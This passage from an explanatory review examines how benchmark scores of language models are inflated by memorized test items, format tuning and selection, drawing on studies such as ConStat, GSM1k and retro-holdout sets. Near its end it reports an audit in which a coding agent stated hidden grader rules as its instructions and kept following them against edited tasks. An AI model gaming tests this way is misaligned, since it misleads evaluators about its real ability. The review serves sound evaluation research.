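The choice of alternative formats affects the result. If most of them are strange layouts, such as examples separated by "&", almost any native format will score highest. A tuned model will also do well on near copies of its native format, so the native format won't stand out if the list contains only those. The evaluator should therefore fix the list in advance. With 1,000 questions, formats that differ by a point can easily swap ranks by chance, so close ranks mean little.

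A poor rank is easier to interpret. If 11 of 19 ordinary alternatives beat the native format, the model is unlikely to have been fitted to that exact layout. It may still have been trained on many lettered questions, which would raise its score in most of the 20 formats.

### ConStat

*ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) turns the use of reference models into a formal statistical test. It defines contamination by the effect on the score rather than by what was in the training data. A model is contaminated if, relative to other models, it does significantly better on a benchmark than expected from its result on a similar reference benchmark. The cause may be memorized items or a developer's habit of picking the model version with the best score. In principle, the definition also includes format tuning.

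The test works as follows:

1. Run a set of reference models on the original benchmark and on the reference benchmark. Dekoninck and colleagues used 20 models from well-known developers, plus an imaginary one that guesses at random.
2. Fit a smooth curve through the results that gives the expected original score for each score on the reference benchmark.
3. Run the suspected model on both benchmarks, and subtract its expected original score from its actual one.
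4. Repeat the calculation many times on random resamples of the questions and the reference models, to see how much the result varies by chance.

If H is the curve, the estimated inflation is

δ = score on the original − H(score on the reference benchmark)

In the paper's illustration, a model scores 72% on the original benchmark and 60% on the reference benchmark. Because the reference benchmark is easier, a model that scores 60% on it should score only about 37% on the original. The estimated inflation is therefore 35 points, rather than the 12 points given by simple subtraction. This correction accounts for differences in difficulty, which could have explained the right-hand invented model's 8-point lead on old questions.

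Dekoninck and colleagues distinguish three levels of contamination, depending on the reference benchmark:

| Level | Reference benchmark | What a positive result means |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax-specific | The original questions, reworded | The advantage does not carry over to new wording |
| Sample-specific | New synthetic questions modelled on the originals | The advantage does not carry over to new questions of the same kind |
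| Benchmark-specific | A different benchmark for the same task | The advantage does not carry over to another test |

"Syntax" here refers to the wording of a question, not its labels or delimiters. None of the levels isolates surface format. The sample-specific level corresponds to the replica gap in the native format, corrected for difficulty. A model tuned to the benchmark's layout will pass this level as long as the synthetic questions keep that layout. The benchmark-specific level changes the layout, but it also changes the questions and often the task.

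Microsoft's Phi-2 showed the largest effect among the reference models. It scored 58.9% on GSM8K, 36.4 points more than its MathQA result predicted. Dekoninck and colleagues suspect this is because GSM8K lets a model write out its reasoning, while MathQA is multiple-choice and requires an immediate answer. If so, most of the gap reflects the difference in answer format rather than an inflated GSM8K score. They advise interpreting this level more cautiously than the other two.

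#### Results on deliberately contaminated models

To check the test, Dekoninck and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-Instruct-7b and Phi-2 on questions from GSM8K, ARC-Challenge, MMLU and HellaSwag. They trained on only half of each benchmark, so the performance gap between the halves gave the true effect. After they excluded nine failed training runs, 61 contaminated models remained, 46 trained on the original questions and 15 on reworded ones.

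ConStat detected sample-specific contamination in 98% of the 61 models and syntax-specific contamination in 89% of the 46. The best competing methods reached 71% and 85%, even though the researchers had tuned them on clean questions that an outside evaluator would not have. ConStat's estimates agreed closely with the true effects (r² = 0.94, where 1 is a perfect fit).

The GSM8K models suggest that item memory depends only partly on wording. Among those with detectable syntax-specific contamination, the estimated effect was on average 2.28 times as large with new questions as with reworded ones. Rewording therefore removed somewhat less than half of the gain, and the rest disappeared only with new questions. Models trained for just one pass over the data, or on reworded questions, showed no syntax-specific contamination, so a rewording test would have missed them even though they had trained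 on the benchmark's content.

#### Results on public models

Dekoninck and colleagues then tested each reference model against the others. None showed syntax-specific contamination, but three showed the sample-specific kind:

| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy | Estimated inflation | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7b-v0.1 | GSM8K | 39.0% | 8.3 points | 4.5 |
| Llama-3-70b | ARC-Challenge | 69.0% | 6.6 points | 3.2 |
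| Llama-2-Instruct-70b | HellaSwag | 85.6% | 3.4 points | 1.3 |
| Mistral-7b-v0.1 | HellaSwag | 83.7% | 3.1 points | 1.3 |

They removed Mistral-7b-v0.1 from the reference set and kept the other two. Contaminated reference models raise the expected score, so keeping them makes the test less likely to falsely flag a clean model but more likely to miss a contaminated one.

Yi-34b's scores on ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag were each inflated by an estimated amount of about 6 points. Yi-6b, which Alzahrani and colleagues had suspected of being fitted to MMLU's style, showed no significant contamination. This is some evidence that Yi-6b had not memorized test items, but it doesn't settle whether the model was fitted to MMLU's style, because the test did not change the format.

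The three top-ranked 7-billion-parameter models on Hugging Face's leaderboard in May 2024 had about 9 points of sample-specific inflation on GSM8K. They also had benchmark-specific effects above 10 points on GSM8K, HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge, measured against reference benchmarks that were not part of the leaderboard. Dekoninck and colleagues suggest selection as a possible cause. The leaderboard listed thousands of models, and people who merge existing models into new ones often choose the settings by benchmark score. Such selection can favour a benchmark's layout as well as its content, and these results cannot separate the two.

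The synthetic questions are a weak point because they may contain more wrong answers than the originals or be easier for GPT-4 Turbo, which wrote them. The curve corrects for differences that affect all models alike, but it cannot correct for a quirk of the new questions that lowers one model's score more than the reference models' scores.

#### Applying the test to formats

The reference benchmark could also be the same new items in an altered format. ConStat's curve would then predict a model's native-format score from its altered-format score, and δ would be the excess format drop, with an estimate of its uncertainty. The left invented model scored 79% on new items in the native format and 71% in the altered one. If reference models that score 71% in the altered format usually score 73% in the native one, the invented model's excess drop is 6 points. The reference models would not need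 to be equally capable, since the curve covers a range of scores. Dekoninck and colleagues did not run this version.

### Two 2026 studies that checked their own gains

Researchers who train a model are well placed to check for format learning because they can compare the model with its earlier version. Two papers from 2026 report such checks, made after training had raised scores on the papers' own tests.

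#### Writing instructions

In *How2Everything* (2026), Chang, Lo and colleagues trained models to write step-by-step instructions for tasks such as glazing nuts or selling a share in an apartment. Their benchmark has 7,000 such tasks, drawn from web pages on 14 topics. A language-model judge compares each reply with a reference procedure and marks it as a failure if a missing or wrong step would prevent the reader from reaching the goal. Reinforcement learning with this judge raised the scores of three models by 10 to 13 points. Qwen3-8B rose from 38.5% to 48.6%.

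Presentation had a large effect on these scores. The reward included checks that steps were numbered correctly and that replies were close to the reference in length. In a preliminary run without the length check, Qwen3-8B reached 67.0%, with replies about 50% longer than the references. The extra 18 points probably came largely from the judge scoring longer answers higher. Chang and colleagues controlled for this, but it shows how much a model can gain by learning a judge's biases.

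They proposed two checks on whether the remaining gain came from learning the task's format. In one, they applied the same training to versions of Olmo 3 7B saved at different stages of pretraining. If the model were mainly learning a format, they argue, early versions should gain about as much as late ones. Instead, the gain from reinforcement learning grew from 3.6 points for a version 10% of the way through pretraining to 20.3 points for the final one.

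This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a better layout only helps when the steps are otherwise sound. If learning the format fixes a constant share of the sound procedures that a model would otherwise present badly, a model that knows more procedures gains more points. Chang and colleagues' counts of formatting errors are more convincing. At the end of pretraining, Olmo 3 7B wrote the wrong number of steps in only 3.4% of its replies and repeated a step in 1.5%. Correcting those errors could not add 20 points, although the counts don't cover subtler matters such as the level of detail.

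The other check trained Qwen3-8B on a single topic. If the gain came mainly from format, it should carry over to all topics, whichever one the model trained on. The main text does not discuss the outcome, but an appendix gives these changes in score:

| Training topics | All 14 topics | Food and dining | Science, mathematics and technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 14 | +10.1 | +9.9 | +6.9 |
| Science, mathematics and technology only | +9.4 | +7.5 | +8.4 |
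| Food and dining only | +5.6 | +8.1 | +1.9 |

Training on science alone produced nearly the whole gain, and the model improved more on fashion (11.5 points) than on science. This is what format learning would look like by the paper's own criterion. Training on dining alone gave a smaller and less even gain, which is evidence against format learning. A general skill, such as remembering to state times and quantities, would also carry over between topics, so the results neither prove that the model learned a format nor support the paper's claim to have ruled that out. A more direct test would have been to ask the trained and untrained models for the same instructions in another layout, such as a paragraph.

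Chang and colleagues also tested for memorization. They trained Olmo 3 models further on data in which certain web pages appeared 0, 1, 3, 6 or 10 times, then tested them on tasks taken from those pages. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, with 1 as a perfect score. For the 7-billion-parameter model, perplexity fell from 10.4 on unseen pages to 1.4 on pages seen ten times, so it had nearly memorized them. Yet its score on the tasks rose only from 14.0% to 16.5%. The 32-billion-parameter model's score rose from 33.3% to 37.9%. Both models did slightly better on pages they had seen once than on those they had seen ten times. Nearly memorizing a source therefore raised scores by only a few points when the task required the content in a different form.

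#### Drawing random numbers

Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, taught models to draw random numbers. Each prompt names a probability distribution, such as a bell curve with a certain mean and width, and asks for one number and nothing else. Without this training, models are bad at the task and tend to return the same few numbers. Baldelli and colleagues fine-tuned 12 models in two ways, on the exact target probabilities or on numbers sampled from them.

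All the training prompts had the same wording, so the models might have learned to respond to that wording and not to the distribution it described. To check, Baldelli and colleagues ran 18 prompts in four versions: the original, one with the distribution's parameters in a structured data format (JSON), one with an irrelevant sentence about the weather in front, and one phrased as a polite question. The prompts involved types of distribution that the models had not trained on, so they count as new items. The error measure is the distance between the model's probabilities for the next token and the correct ones, with 0 as a perfect match. For two of the models, trained on exact probabilities, the results were:

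| Model | Original wording | JSON | Weather sentence | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 4.14 | 2.96 | 4.50 | 3.33 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Gemma-3-12B, untrained | 6.82 | 6.43 | 6.77 | 7.65 |
| Gemma-3-12B, trained | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

For all 12 models and both training methods, the trained model had a smaller error on its worst version than the untrained model had on its best. The trained Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B each did about equally well on every version. Some small models varied more. Qwen3-1.7B, trained on sampled numbers, had an error of 1.10 with JSON and between 0.53 and 0.73 with the other versions.

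This is good evidence that the models did not depend on the exact training prompt. The test uses new items and several formats, and it compares the models with themselves before training, which is the best possible reference. The format changes are mild, though, since the weather version contains the whole original prompt and all four versions ask for only a number.

The test therefore varies the format of the question but never the format of the answer. During training, the models learned to write numbers with up to five decimal places, and the error measure compares their probabilities with numbers written that way. An untrained model that draws suitable numbers but writes them differently would get a poor score. Part of the improvement could come from learning this way of writing numbers, and that part would appear under all four wordings. To address this, Baldelli and colleagues use a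 second measure in their main experiments that compares only the values of the numbers. On that measure the typical error fell by a factor of two to four, so the models got better at the task itself. The paper does not report this measure for the reworded prompts.

Other results suggest the training also taught a habit of giving short answers. When the researchers asked models to write multiple-choice questions, training on exact probabilities lowered the share of usable questions for seven of the 12 models, including a drop from 100% to 21% for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B. The same model's accuracy on a 100-question sample of GSM8K fell from 62% to 2%, even though the scoring rule accepted the right final number anywhere in the reply. Baldelli and colleagues think training on short replies without reasoning may have discouraged models from working problems out. Rewording the questions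 could not have revealed such a habit, because it concerns the form of the answer.

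## What a score gap on a replica test set shows

Most studies that use a replica set run it in only one format, so they get a single replica gap and not the four scores of the two-by-two comparison. To see what that gap can contain, write each score as a sum:

original score = a + m + t₁ + e₁

replica score = a − d + t₂ + e₂

Here a is the accuracy the model would have on the original questions without memorization or tuning. Item memorization adds m points on the original set. Format tuning adds t₁ points on the original set and t₂ on the replica. The replica is d points harder, and e₁ and e₂ are chance. Subtracting the second line from the first gives

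replica gap = m + (t₁ − t₂) + d + (e₁ − e₂)

A gap can therefore come from item memory, a mismatch in format, a difference in difficulty, or noise. If the replica copies the format exactly, t₁ equals t₂ and the tuning cancels out, however large it is. If the replica's style drifts from the original's, a tuned model keeps only part of its advantage, and a gap appears although the model has memorized nothing. With invented numbers, and leaving chance aside:

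| Situation | m | t₁ | t₂ | d | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned model, exact copy of the format | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Tuned model, replica with a different style | 0 | 8 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Memorized items, exact copy of the format | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Memorized items, slightly easier replica | 5 | 0 | 0 | −4 | 1 |

Zhang and colleagues took the method from *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, a 2019 study in which Recht and colleagues made new test sets for the image collections CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and compared classifiers' accuracy on the public and new sets. The same difficulty arises there, because the new photographs can be harder to classify than the old ones even if no classifier has overfitted.

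### Writing GSM1k

GSM1k, from Scale AI, is the best-known replica of a language-model benchmark. It has 1,205 arithmetic word problems in the style of GSM8K. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and had to write a new one that took a given number of steps to solve. These step counts were chosen to match GSM8K's. The writers were not allowed to use language models. Annotators were paid about $180,000 in total for writing and checking the problems.

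The writers produced 2,108 problems. A second group solved them without seeing the intended answers, and Zhang and colleagues dropped every problem where the two answers differed, leaving 1,419. A quality audit reduced these to 1,375. The new problems tended to have slightly larger answers than GSM8K's, so the researchers discarded another 170 to make the answer sizes similar.

In one of three checks that GSM1k matched GSM8K, nineteen annotators looked at groups of five problems, four from GSM8K and one from GSM1k, and tried to find the odd one out. They succeeded in 21.8% of 1,205 attempts, and the difference from the 20% expected by guessing could easily be chance. This is good evidence that the two sets look alike to people.

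The checks on difficulty are weaker. Fourteen people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes, averaging 4.07 from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k. Zhang and colleagues conclude that GSM1k is about as hard as GSM8K, or perhaps slightly easier. But if the two averages are independent, their difference of 0.29 has a standard error of about 0.4, so GSM1k could also be somewhat harder. The test also measures speed more than accuracy.

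The last check used GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predates GSM8K, and their scores on the two sets differed little. However, the largest GPT-2 model solved only 0.9% of GSM8K and 0.7% of GSM1k. When a model fails almost every problem, we can't tell from its scores whether one set is a few points harder than the other for a model that solves half the problems.

### The gaps in 2024

Zhang and colleagues ran both sets with the same prompt, which contained five random examples from GSM8K's training problems. Any skill at copying GSM8K's answer marker therefore cancels out of the gap. Ten of the 63 models in their results show the range:

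| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Gap | Gap with a second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 82.6% | 75.4% | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 50.2% | 44.8% | 5.4 | 1.3 |
| Phi-3-medium-128k | 86.9% | 82.5% | 4.4 | −0.5 |
| Mixtral-8x22B-Instruct | 87.2% | 84.6% | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | 0.2 | −1.2 |
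| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% | −0.1 | −1.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | −2.2 | −0.6 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL | 18.7% | 21.7% | −3.1 | 6.4 |

The standard error of a gap is about 2.0 points for a model scoring near 50% and 1.2 for one near 90%. Zhang and colleagues describe their significance test as two-tailed, or able to detect gaps in either direction, but the p-values they list are one-tailed and so half as large as two-tailed values would be. With a two-tailed test at the 5% level, 17 of the 63 gaps are significantly above zero and two are significantly below. Chance alone would produce one or two in each direction.

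The GSM1k paper singles out Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models as systematically overfitted, because nearly every release in both families did worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K. The case is stronger for Phi, whose six models have an average gap of 3.8 points. The ten Mistral models average 2.3 points, hardly more than the average of 2.1 for all 63 models, and only one of the ten gaps is statistically significant by itself. All the models answered the same questions, so if GSM1k were two points harder than GSM8K, most of the gaps in any family would be positive even without overfitting.

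All 16 models that scored between 40% and 70% on GSM8K did worse on GSM1k, by 4.3 points on average. This pattern suggests a difference in difficulty, though all 16 may have overfitted. GSM1k may contain slightly more problems that are just too hard for models of middling ability, which neither the timed test nor GPT-2 could have shown.

Stronger models provide a better comparison. GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini Pro scored 76% to 79% on GSM8K, with gaps between −0.1 and 0.9 points. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 75% with a gap of 6.2 points, and Phi-3-mini-4k scored 79% with a gap of 4.0. If the three commercial models are a fair reference, a difference in difficulty between the two test sets explains little of those larger gaps.

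The leading models of the time had almost no gap, and Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations. The developers may have kept test data out of training more carefully, or the models may have become good enough at arithmetic to solve new problems whether or not they had seen the old ones. The researchers favour the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and it seems unlikely that the company took care to keep test data out of training for only its largest model.

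The second explanation also follows from what memory can add. If a model can solve a share a of the questions without help and has a usable memorized answer to a share s of them, chosen independently, then

m = s × (1 − a)

Memorization raises a model's score only on questions it would otherwise get wrong. A model that has memorized half the test gains 25 points if it could have solved half the questions anyway, but only 2.5 points if it could have solved 95% of them. A strong model can therefore show a gap near zero even if it has memorized much of the test.

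Even the models with large gaps could solve new problems. Phi-2 got just over half of GSM1k right, close to the score of Llama-2-70B, which has more than 25 times as many parameters. A 6-point gap means the GSM8K score is too high by up to about 6 points. It doesn't mean the rest of the score comes from memory.

Dekoninck and colleagues used their synthetic replica of GSM8K to estimate that Mistral-7B-v0.1's score was inflated by 8.3 points, but they found no significant inflation for Phi-2. On GSM1k, Mistral-7B-v0.1 has a gap of 2.7 points, which is not significant, while Phi-2 has a gap of 6.3 points. Part of the measured gap must therefore depend on who wrote the new questions, or on how the analysis adjusts for difficulty, rather than on the model.

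### The same comparison with other prompts

Zhang and colleagues also tested all the models with a second prompt. Its eight solved examples do not come from GSM8K, and their solutions end with a sentence like "The answer is 39." instead of the marker. The two prompts together provide results for all four cells of the two-by-two comparison, although Zhang and colleagues do not analyse them that way.

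Across the 63 models, the average gap falls from 2.1 to 1.5 points. So only about half a point of that gap depended on GSM8K's own examples and answer style. The rest must come from memorization that helps with either prompt, the way the questions are written, or a difference in difficulty between the tests.

Individual models changed much more. Only five of the 17 gaps that were significant with the first prompt were also significant with the second: those of Yi-6B-Chat, Math-Shepherd, Phi-1.5, Xwin-Math-13B and Cohere's Command. The gap for Phi-3-medium-128k fell from 4.4 points to −0.5. Seven other models had significant gaps only with the second prompt, including an early version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose gap rose from 0.5 to 3.5. Zhang and colleagues say that the general trend of which families overfit stays similar. This is true of Phi, whose average gap is 2.3 points with the second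 prompt, but the Mistral average falls to 0.9, below the average for all models.

The choice of prompt can make a gap misleading, as it did for DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL. The model solved 18.7% of GSM8K with the first prompt and 76.0% with the second, so most of its failures with the first presumably came from how it wrote its answers. Its gap went from −3.1 to +6.4, one of the larger gaps in the study. Anyone who had run only the first prompt would have concluded that the model did slightly better on new questions.

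People also read the answers of 11 models, mostly strong ones, and found many correct answers that the scoring program had missed. Claude 3 Opus's GSM8K score rose from 80% to 95.5%, and its GSM1k score went from 2.3 points above its GSM8K score to 0.3 points below. The average gap between the two sets for the 11 models rose from about 0.1 points to 0.9. Zhang and colleagues see no meaningful change, which is fair as far as overfitting is concerned. However, they had cited the Claude models' better scores on GSM1k as a sign that it is slightly easier, and that difference largely disappears when people grade the answers.

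In the families with the largest gaps, a gap remained in nearly every case when the prompt used between one and ten GSM8K examples in the standard layout. Two prompts with GSM8K problems rewritten in the second prompt's style gave results that varied considerably with the choice of examples, though the overall pattern was similar. These results are therefore better evidence that the gaps exist in these families than of their size or order.

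Pythia-12b's scores do not fit well with the view that GSM1k is the easier set. Braun suggests the Pythia models as a control for GSM8K because their training text predates the benchmark's wide circulation. With the second prompt, Pythia-12b solved 4.9% of GSM8K and 3.0% of GSM1k, a significant difference, though the model had little chance to memorize test items. But with 63 models, a few such results will arise by chance, and a model this weak may get most of its correct answers by luck.

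### What the likelihood of the text explains

If memorized questions cause the gap, models with larger gaps should find the GSM8K test set more predictable. Zhang and colleagues measured this with the average log-likelihood per character:

(1/c) × Σ ln p(token | the tokens before it)

where c is the number of characters. A higher value means that the model would be more likely to produce the text. They found a positive relationship with the gap. Their abstract gives it as a Spearman r² of 0.36, but the analysis itself gives a rank correlation of 0.36, with p = 0.03. The second reading fits better with the other rank measure they report, a Kendall's τ of 0.29. If it is right, the squared value is only 0.13, so differences in likelihood account for about an eighth of the variation in the models' ranks.

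The measure is also affected by things other than memorization. A model trained on a lot of mathematics will assign a higher likelihood to any word problem, including those in GSM1k. Subtracting the likelihood of GSM1k's text would have removed some of this effect.

Several models do not fit the relationship at all:

- Mixtral-8x22B had the lowest likelihood of all the models and its instruction-tuned version the highest, yet their gaps were similar, at 2.0 and 2.6 points.
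- Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL had one of the largest gaps but a fairly low likelihood. Its developers trained it with a reward model that judges each step of a solution. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this leaked information about correct solutions to GSM8K problems, even if the problems themselves were never in the data.
- The Llemma models, whose training data are public, had a high likelihood and almost no gap. Their developers had found a very small number of GSM8K problems in the data.

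The Llemma models were contaminated but showed no visible gain from it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that leaked test items probably don't fully explain the other gaps, and suggest that developers also collected training data similar to GSM8K or chose model versions by their GSM8K scores. Collecting similar data is a form of training on the test task, and whether it produces a replica gap depends on how narrow the learning is. Better general arithmetic or familiarity with this kind of word problem should also help on GSM1k. Only learning specific to GSM8K, such as the habits of its writers, would not help on the replica.

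Zhang and colleagues kept all but 50 sample questions private to protect the set. They promised to release the full set by June 2025 or as soon as three open models of different origins reached 95%. In August 2026, Braun still described GSM1k as "not redistributable at all".

### Can anyone tell the replica from the original?

Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Inflation*, set a stricter standard for a replica. They call a set a *retro-holdout* if it could have been a random part of the original benchmark that its creators had held back. A candidate has to pass four tests:

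1. Models from before the benchmark's release score about equally on both sets.
2. The questions are about as similar in meaning to one another within each set as they would be if the two sets were mixed and divided at random.
3. A classifier, in this case a fine-tuned BERT, cannot tell which set a question comes from.
4. People cannot tell either, after seeing ten labelled examples from each set.

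They built such a set by hand for one part of TruthfulQA, the questions on common misconceptions that its creators had not selected for fooling an early model. In the last test, 23 people saw three questions at a time and picked the new one in 31.3% of cases, where guessing would give 33.3%. BERT was right 53.7% of the time, not significantly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The set passed the similarity test more narrowly. The value for the original set was 6.7%, and anything below 5% would have been a failure.

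Passing these tests does not prove that the sets are equivalent. The rule accepts a replica when no test finds a significant difference, and small samples rarely produce one. For the older model Davinci-002, the estimated difference in difficulty was −3.3 points with an uncertainty of 8.0. Haimes and colleagues point out that weak models can miss differences in difficulty, just as a child in elementary school may do equally well on two mathematics tests that differ only in questions far above the child's level. The researchers tried to compensate by giving the older models examples, a more helpful prompt and the chance to name several answers.

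They then tested 20 newer models on both sets, and some scored up to 16 points higher on the public one. The gap was 13.1 points for GPT-3.5, 11.1 for GPT-4 and 8.5 for Mistral 7B. Unlike on GSM1k, the gaps were large for commercial models too.

Both sets used the same prompt, which differed from TruthfulQA's original prompt. The models chose from a list of options whose order changed between runs, while the original method compares probabilities. Any gain from tuning to the original format would therefore have had little effect on these gaps. The main remaining explanations are memorization and a difference in difficulty between the sets. There is separate evidence of memorization. When other researchers hid one wrong option in TruthfulQA questions, these three models reproduced it word for word in 10% to 15% of cases. But Mistral 7B, which had the highest rate, had the smallest gap of the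 three.

A difference in difficulty could still explain part of the gap. TruthfulQA's creators may have taken the most famous misconceptions, leaving lesser-known ones for the replica. A weak model would do badly on both sets, as the first test requires, but a strong model would do better on the original because it had read more corrections of the famous misconceptions. Haimes and colleagues conclude that developers game benchmarks, but their results don't show intent, since training on ordinary web pages that contain the questions could have had the same effect.

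Haimes and colleagues also applied their tests to the 50 published GSM1k questions, comparing them with the 1,319 in GSM8K's test set. The similarity test gave 3.0%, below the threshold, and BERT could tell the sets apart slightly but significantly better than chance. So GSM1k's style seems to differ a little from GSM8K's, although Zhang and colleagues' annotators had not noticed. However, some of the 50 questions may not belong to the final GSM1k. Haimes and colleagues cite a May 2024 version of the GSM1k paper, and Zhang and colleagues say in a later version that the published list had mistakenly included questions from a draft of the set.

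A detectable difference between the two sets does not necessarily lower scores. A classifier might tell the two sets apart because one mentions dollars or birthday parties more often, which hardly affects the arithmetic. The finding means that the format term in the sum may not be exactly zero for GSM1k, but it does not show that the term is large enough to explain a gap of 6 or 8 points.

### Looking for familiarity inside the model

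Braun lists possible explanations for the GSM1k gap that scores alone cannot separate: memorized items, imperfect matching, GSM1k being harder in some respect that nobody matched, and overfitting to what he calls GSM8K's surface conventions. Removing test questions from the training data would fix memorization but would do nothing about heavy training on GSM8K-style problems.

He proposes to look inside the model instead. Each layer of a language model updates a long list of numbers, known as the residual stream, and memorized questions might leave a trace in it. His procedure has four main steps:

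1. Feed the model each question without its answer and record the numbers at every layer.
2. At each layer, train a simple classifier to separate the suspected questions from reference questions that the model has not seen.
3. Split other reference questions into two groups that differ in wording about as much as the suspected and reference questions do, and train classifiers on them in the same way. Neither group is memorized, so these classifiers provide a baseline.
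4. Compare how the accuracy of the two kinds of classifier changes from layer to layer, and use random relabelling to judge whether the difference could be chance.

Leaving out the answer matters because a classifier given the answer might detect that the model does better on the old questions, which is the fact that needs explaining.

All of this requires the two sets to be *exchangeable*: without contamination, someone who saw only the text of a question should do no better than chance at guessing its set. Random assignment before training guarantees this, as with the planted questions in *Hubble*, while a commissioned replica such as GSM1k is only approximately exchangeable with the original. Sets from different dates or websites usually aren't exchangeable, because their topics and vocabulary differ. Braun recommends training a classifier to distinguish GSM8K from GSM1k by text alone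 before making any other comparison. If the classifier can tell them apart, every score gap between the two sets needs a caveat. Haimes and colleagues ran an early version of this check with BERT on a small sample.

The procedure has not yet found contamination. Braun tried it on Pythia models, using passages from their training data and from held-out parts of the same collection in place of questions, and all four well-matched comparisons came out negative. Tests on models that other researchers had deliberately trained on one or two copies of benchmark questions were also negative. One result's p-value rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745 when Braun accounted for uncertainty in the baseline, which is itself an estimate and varied more between random splits than the chance variation he was testing against.

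He leaves applying the method to GSM8K and GSM1k for future work. A negative result there would not rule out memorization, since the method also missed questions known to be in the training data. The method may need more than one or two repetitions, or models may hold no such simple trace of familiarity.

### Test questions written out in full

A cruder method gave much clearer results in late 2026. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave four base models some solved examples and one test question, then let them keep writing after answering. Some models wrote out other questions from the same test set, with options and correct answers, sometimes in the order of the published file. Qin and colleagues counted a question as leaked only if a model reproduced it completely, together with its reference answer, which for GSM8K was the final number.

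| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | Hy3-preview-Base | MiMo-V2.5-Base | ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 85.4% |
| MMLU | <0.1% | <0.1% | 0.5% | 6.9% |
| MATH-500 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Reciting test questions word for word is far stronger evidence of exposure than a replica gap, since neither format tuning nor an easier test could lead a model to reproduce questions it wasn't trained on. One of the recited programming problems preserves a spelling mistake from the original. WinoGrande is an exception, because a model given one question can predict its twin. All four models "leaked" 13% to 14% of it. A low figure doesn't prove that a model wasn't exposed, since it may have been trained on a question without reciting it in this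 test.

The figures do not show how many points a model gains from memory (m). Qin and colleagues recalculate each score with every leaked question marked wrong, which lowers Baidu's ERNIE model from 91.2% to 17.2% on GSM8K, and from 85.2% to 68.6% on average over 20 benchmarks. That moves it from first to last among the four models. But the adjustment assumes that the model could not have solved any of the leaked questions without having seen them. A strong base model could probably solve many of them, so m is likely to be much smaller than the 74 points removed on GSM8K. A replica such as GSM1k would give a better estimate of m, since the model would have to solve new problems of the same kind.

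### Coding agents on altered tasks

Qin and colleagues distinguish "benchleaking", in which test examples enter the training data, from "benchmaxxing", in which a developer optimizes for a benchmark without training on its test examples, for instance by making similar examples or tuning to its answer format. Their evidence for benchmaxxing is high scores that do not carry over to altered or newly written versions of the benchmark. But leaked examples can also produce this pattern, and tuning to an answer format does not produce it if the new version keeps that format.

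Their example is MaxxBench, by Gavin Lo and Justin Lo, which takes 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark for agents that write software. MaxxBench changes each task's requirements or starting code, for example by demanding lowercase filenames, and updates the reference solutions and tests to match. Qin and colleagues ran both versions themselves:

| Model | Successful attempts, original tasks | Successful attempts, altered tasks | Drop |
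|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 points |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 points |

A program that was correct before may be wrong now, so these are not format drops. They are closer to replica gaps, but nobody has measured how much of each drop comes from a change in difficulty. An added requirement gives an agent one more thing to get wrong, even if it has never seen the original task. The two models, from different companies, also lost similar amounts, as one would expect if the altered tasks were simply harder. The difference between their drops is well within chance for 89 tasks with two to four attempts each.

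Memory and tuning may still contribute to the drops. An agent that has learned the original solution could reproduce it and miss the new requirement. Reading the failed attempts would show how many satisfy the old requirement but not the new one. A stronger control would be to add similar requirements to newly written tasks and check whether scores fall as much. Without that control, the drops show that the agents do worse on the altered tasks, but not that the original scores were inflated.

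### Grading rules that the task never stated

The other evidence about agents comes from what they write rather than their scores. Terminal-Bench gives an agent a task to carry out on a computer and checks the outcome with hidden tests. Qin and colleagues report that an audit by Schaeffer and Räuker found that Kimi K3.1 stated rules from these hidden tests as if they were its instructions in 23.3% of its attempts, while its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. When the auditors edited a task to contradict such a rule, Kimi K3.1 kept following the original rule.

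Qin and colleagues repeated the search on Terminal-Bench 4.0, with one attempt per task. In one condition, the agent worked normally. In the other, they wrote the start of the model's reasoning so that it would list the instructions it had received. A second language model then looked for hidden rules that were not in the task. In the normal condition, the rules also had to be absent from anything the agent had read while working.

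| Condition | Kimi-K3.1-Pro | Kimi-K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal work | 9 of 63 tasks (14.3%) | 1 of 63 (1.6%) |
| Listing its instructions | 34 of 66 tasks (51.5%) | 6 of 66 (9.1%) |

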